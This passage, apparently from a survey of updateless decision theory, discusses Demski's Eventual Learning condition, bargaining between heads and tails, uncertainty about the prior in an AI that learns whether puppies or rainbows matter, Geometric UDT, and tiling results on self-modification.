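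The lizards play the same role as No-mega, the being that rewards refusers, except that this agent already knows which world it is in. As with No-mega, one reader replied that opposite creatures might cancel them out. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he doubts everything would cancel. Another reader pointed out that ordinary agents can also have silly priors; somebody might avoid apples all her life because she thinks a god will reward her for it after death. Demski answered that updateless agents face this problem in addition to the lizards, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. This seems correct, because even conclusive evidence of being on Earth does not reduce the weight an updateless agent gives the lizards.

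To learn what world it lives in, an agent has to start with a broad prior, which will contain many strange possibilities. Demski therefore considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At each time $t$, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the prior $P_{f(t)}$, where $P_n$ is what it would believe after updating on everything it had seen by time $n$. The time $f(t)$ is earlier than $t$ but grows without bound, so the agent keeps moving to later beliefs.

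Suppose that in any week the agent uses the beliefs it held when it was half as old. If Omega tosses its coin in week 100, the agent pays until week 200, when the beliefs it uses begin to include the toss. By then it has lost $10,000. In the same way, it eventually stops trying to please the lizards. But if Omega tosses a new coin just before week 300, the agent still pays that week, because it is using its beliefs from week 150.

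This agent is dynamically inconsistent. Before the first toss, it values every extra week of payments at $4,950, so it would like to bind itself never to stop. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that the usual case for updateless choice relies on an unstated assumption that the prior fits the decision problem, although an agent would normally have to learn what problem it faced. He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

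A reviewer of the essay agreed in December 2025 that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless. The reviewer would keep the original prior for physical facts and learn about logical ones, which resembles the proposal to update on computations only. Such an agent would stop paying when the bet depends on a digit of pi but keep paying when it depends on a coin toss.

### Bargaining between heads and tails

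Demski also describes a way of paying only some of the time. The agent treats heads and tails as two parties who must agree on a policy, instead of averaging over them. He assumes the agent starts with $500, Omega will visit five times because of one toss, and the agent maximizes the product of the two final sums. Maximizing this product gives the Nash bargaining solution if both sides would get nothing without a deal.

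| Times the agent would pay | Money after heads | Money after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximized its average wealth would pay all five times. Paying twice also maximizes the average logarithm of the agent's wealth, as a Kelly bettor aims to do. The bargain therefore provides the caution that Soto found missing from strict updateless choice, since the agent never loses everything on tails to win a larger prize on heads.

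The weakness of the idea is that the tails side has no reason to bargain, since it gives up money and gets nothing back. Demski answers that the payments might be part of a larger bargain in which each side gains, but he has not worked out what that bargain would be.

In the comments on Demski's essay, a reader objected that in any single decision an agent either acts on what it has learned or does not, so it cannot get the benefits of both. Demski replied that an agent facing many such decisions can act on what it has learned in some and not in others. Both points are correct. An agent that pays two times out of five gives up part of the prize on heads in return for a smaller loss on tails, and how much to give up still depends on its values and prior.

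### Uncertainty about the prior itself

Demski's main reason for revising a prior is that people do not know exactly which prior they endorse. Suppose somebody builds an updateless AI to act on human beliefs, but cannot tell which of two priors represents those beliefs. If the AI can find out, the builder will surely want it to use what it finds. Demski argues that people are in the same position when they reflect on their own beliefs, and so should be willing to replace a prior as they learn which one is correct.

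A reader answered that an updateless agent can already do this. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. An updateless agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the one with $100. Without enough time, it will open neither, because choosing at random would lose $4,950 on average.

Demski accepts this for many cases but describes others in which it fails. An AI thinks it equally likely that its true values favour puppies or rainbows. It will be able to find out which, and it can fill the world with either one. Puppies are worth 90 if its true values favour them, and rainbows, which are easier to make, are worth 100 if its true values favour them instead. In the simplest version, each set of values applies only to the world where it is the true one. In the other version, each set applies equally to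 both possible worlds, and Demski calls such values nosy neighbours.

| Policy | Values care about their own world | Values care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Find out, then make what matters | 95 | 95 |

In the simplest version, the AI's best policy is to find out whether puppies or rainbows matter. In the version with nosy neighbours, the AI gives half the weight to rainbow values that want rainbows even in the world where puppies matter, so its best policy is to make rainbows whatever the evidence shows. Demski thinks that similar possibilities would stop an updateless agent from learning which prior is correct. A broad prior is likely to contain some of them, and they are hard to rule out in advance.

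His follow-up, *Geometric UDT* (2025), takes up this example and combines updateless choice with bargaining. It scores each option by multiplying the amounts the two sets of values receive. Making only rainbows scores zero, because puppy values get nothing, while finding out scores 90 × 100 = 9,000. Deliberately making the wrong thing in each world scores just as well if the values are perfectly nosy, so finding out scores highest only if each cares slightly more about its own world. The method also has trouble when one possible set of values is the exact opposite of another, because any change that helps one harms the other.

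Whether this is an improvement depends on what the even odds represent. In an exchange about the proposal, Demski agreed the AI should make only rainbows if a half-and-half mixture is what people really want. If the odds represent uncertainty about which one they want, he thinks the AI should find out. The other person suspected that this distinction disappears if both sets of values really are nosy, since rainbows in either world would then count toward the rainbow values. The bargaining method is therefore easiest to defend when nosy values are an accident of a badly chosen prior, as Demski generally thinks they are.

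Macé and colleagues introduced open-minded updatelessness, which Demski describes, in a definition last edited in May 2026, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This description doesn't specify which changes to allow. The usual argument for being strictly updateless is that an agent that allows any change may want to bind itself against making it. But that argument works only if a strictly updateless agent would not want to change itself, and Demski pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved this.

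A reader of Demski's essay doubted that the claim was true in general. A person's decision about how to program an AI may be good evidence of what other people will decide. The AI's own decision a thousand years later would be better evidence of what other advanced AIs will do. The person might therefore not want the AI to act on correlations that the person does not share. Demski replied that any proof would need to assume there are no such differences, and that the assumption might still be reasonable.

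*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first proofs for several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated paper that tries to weaken their assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent using Dai's original version has no strict preference for modifying itself. The theorem assumes that the agent has a coherent prior and already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would know every digit of pi, so it could never treat a digit as a coin flip.
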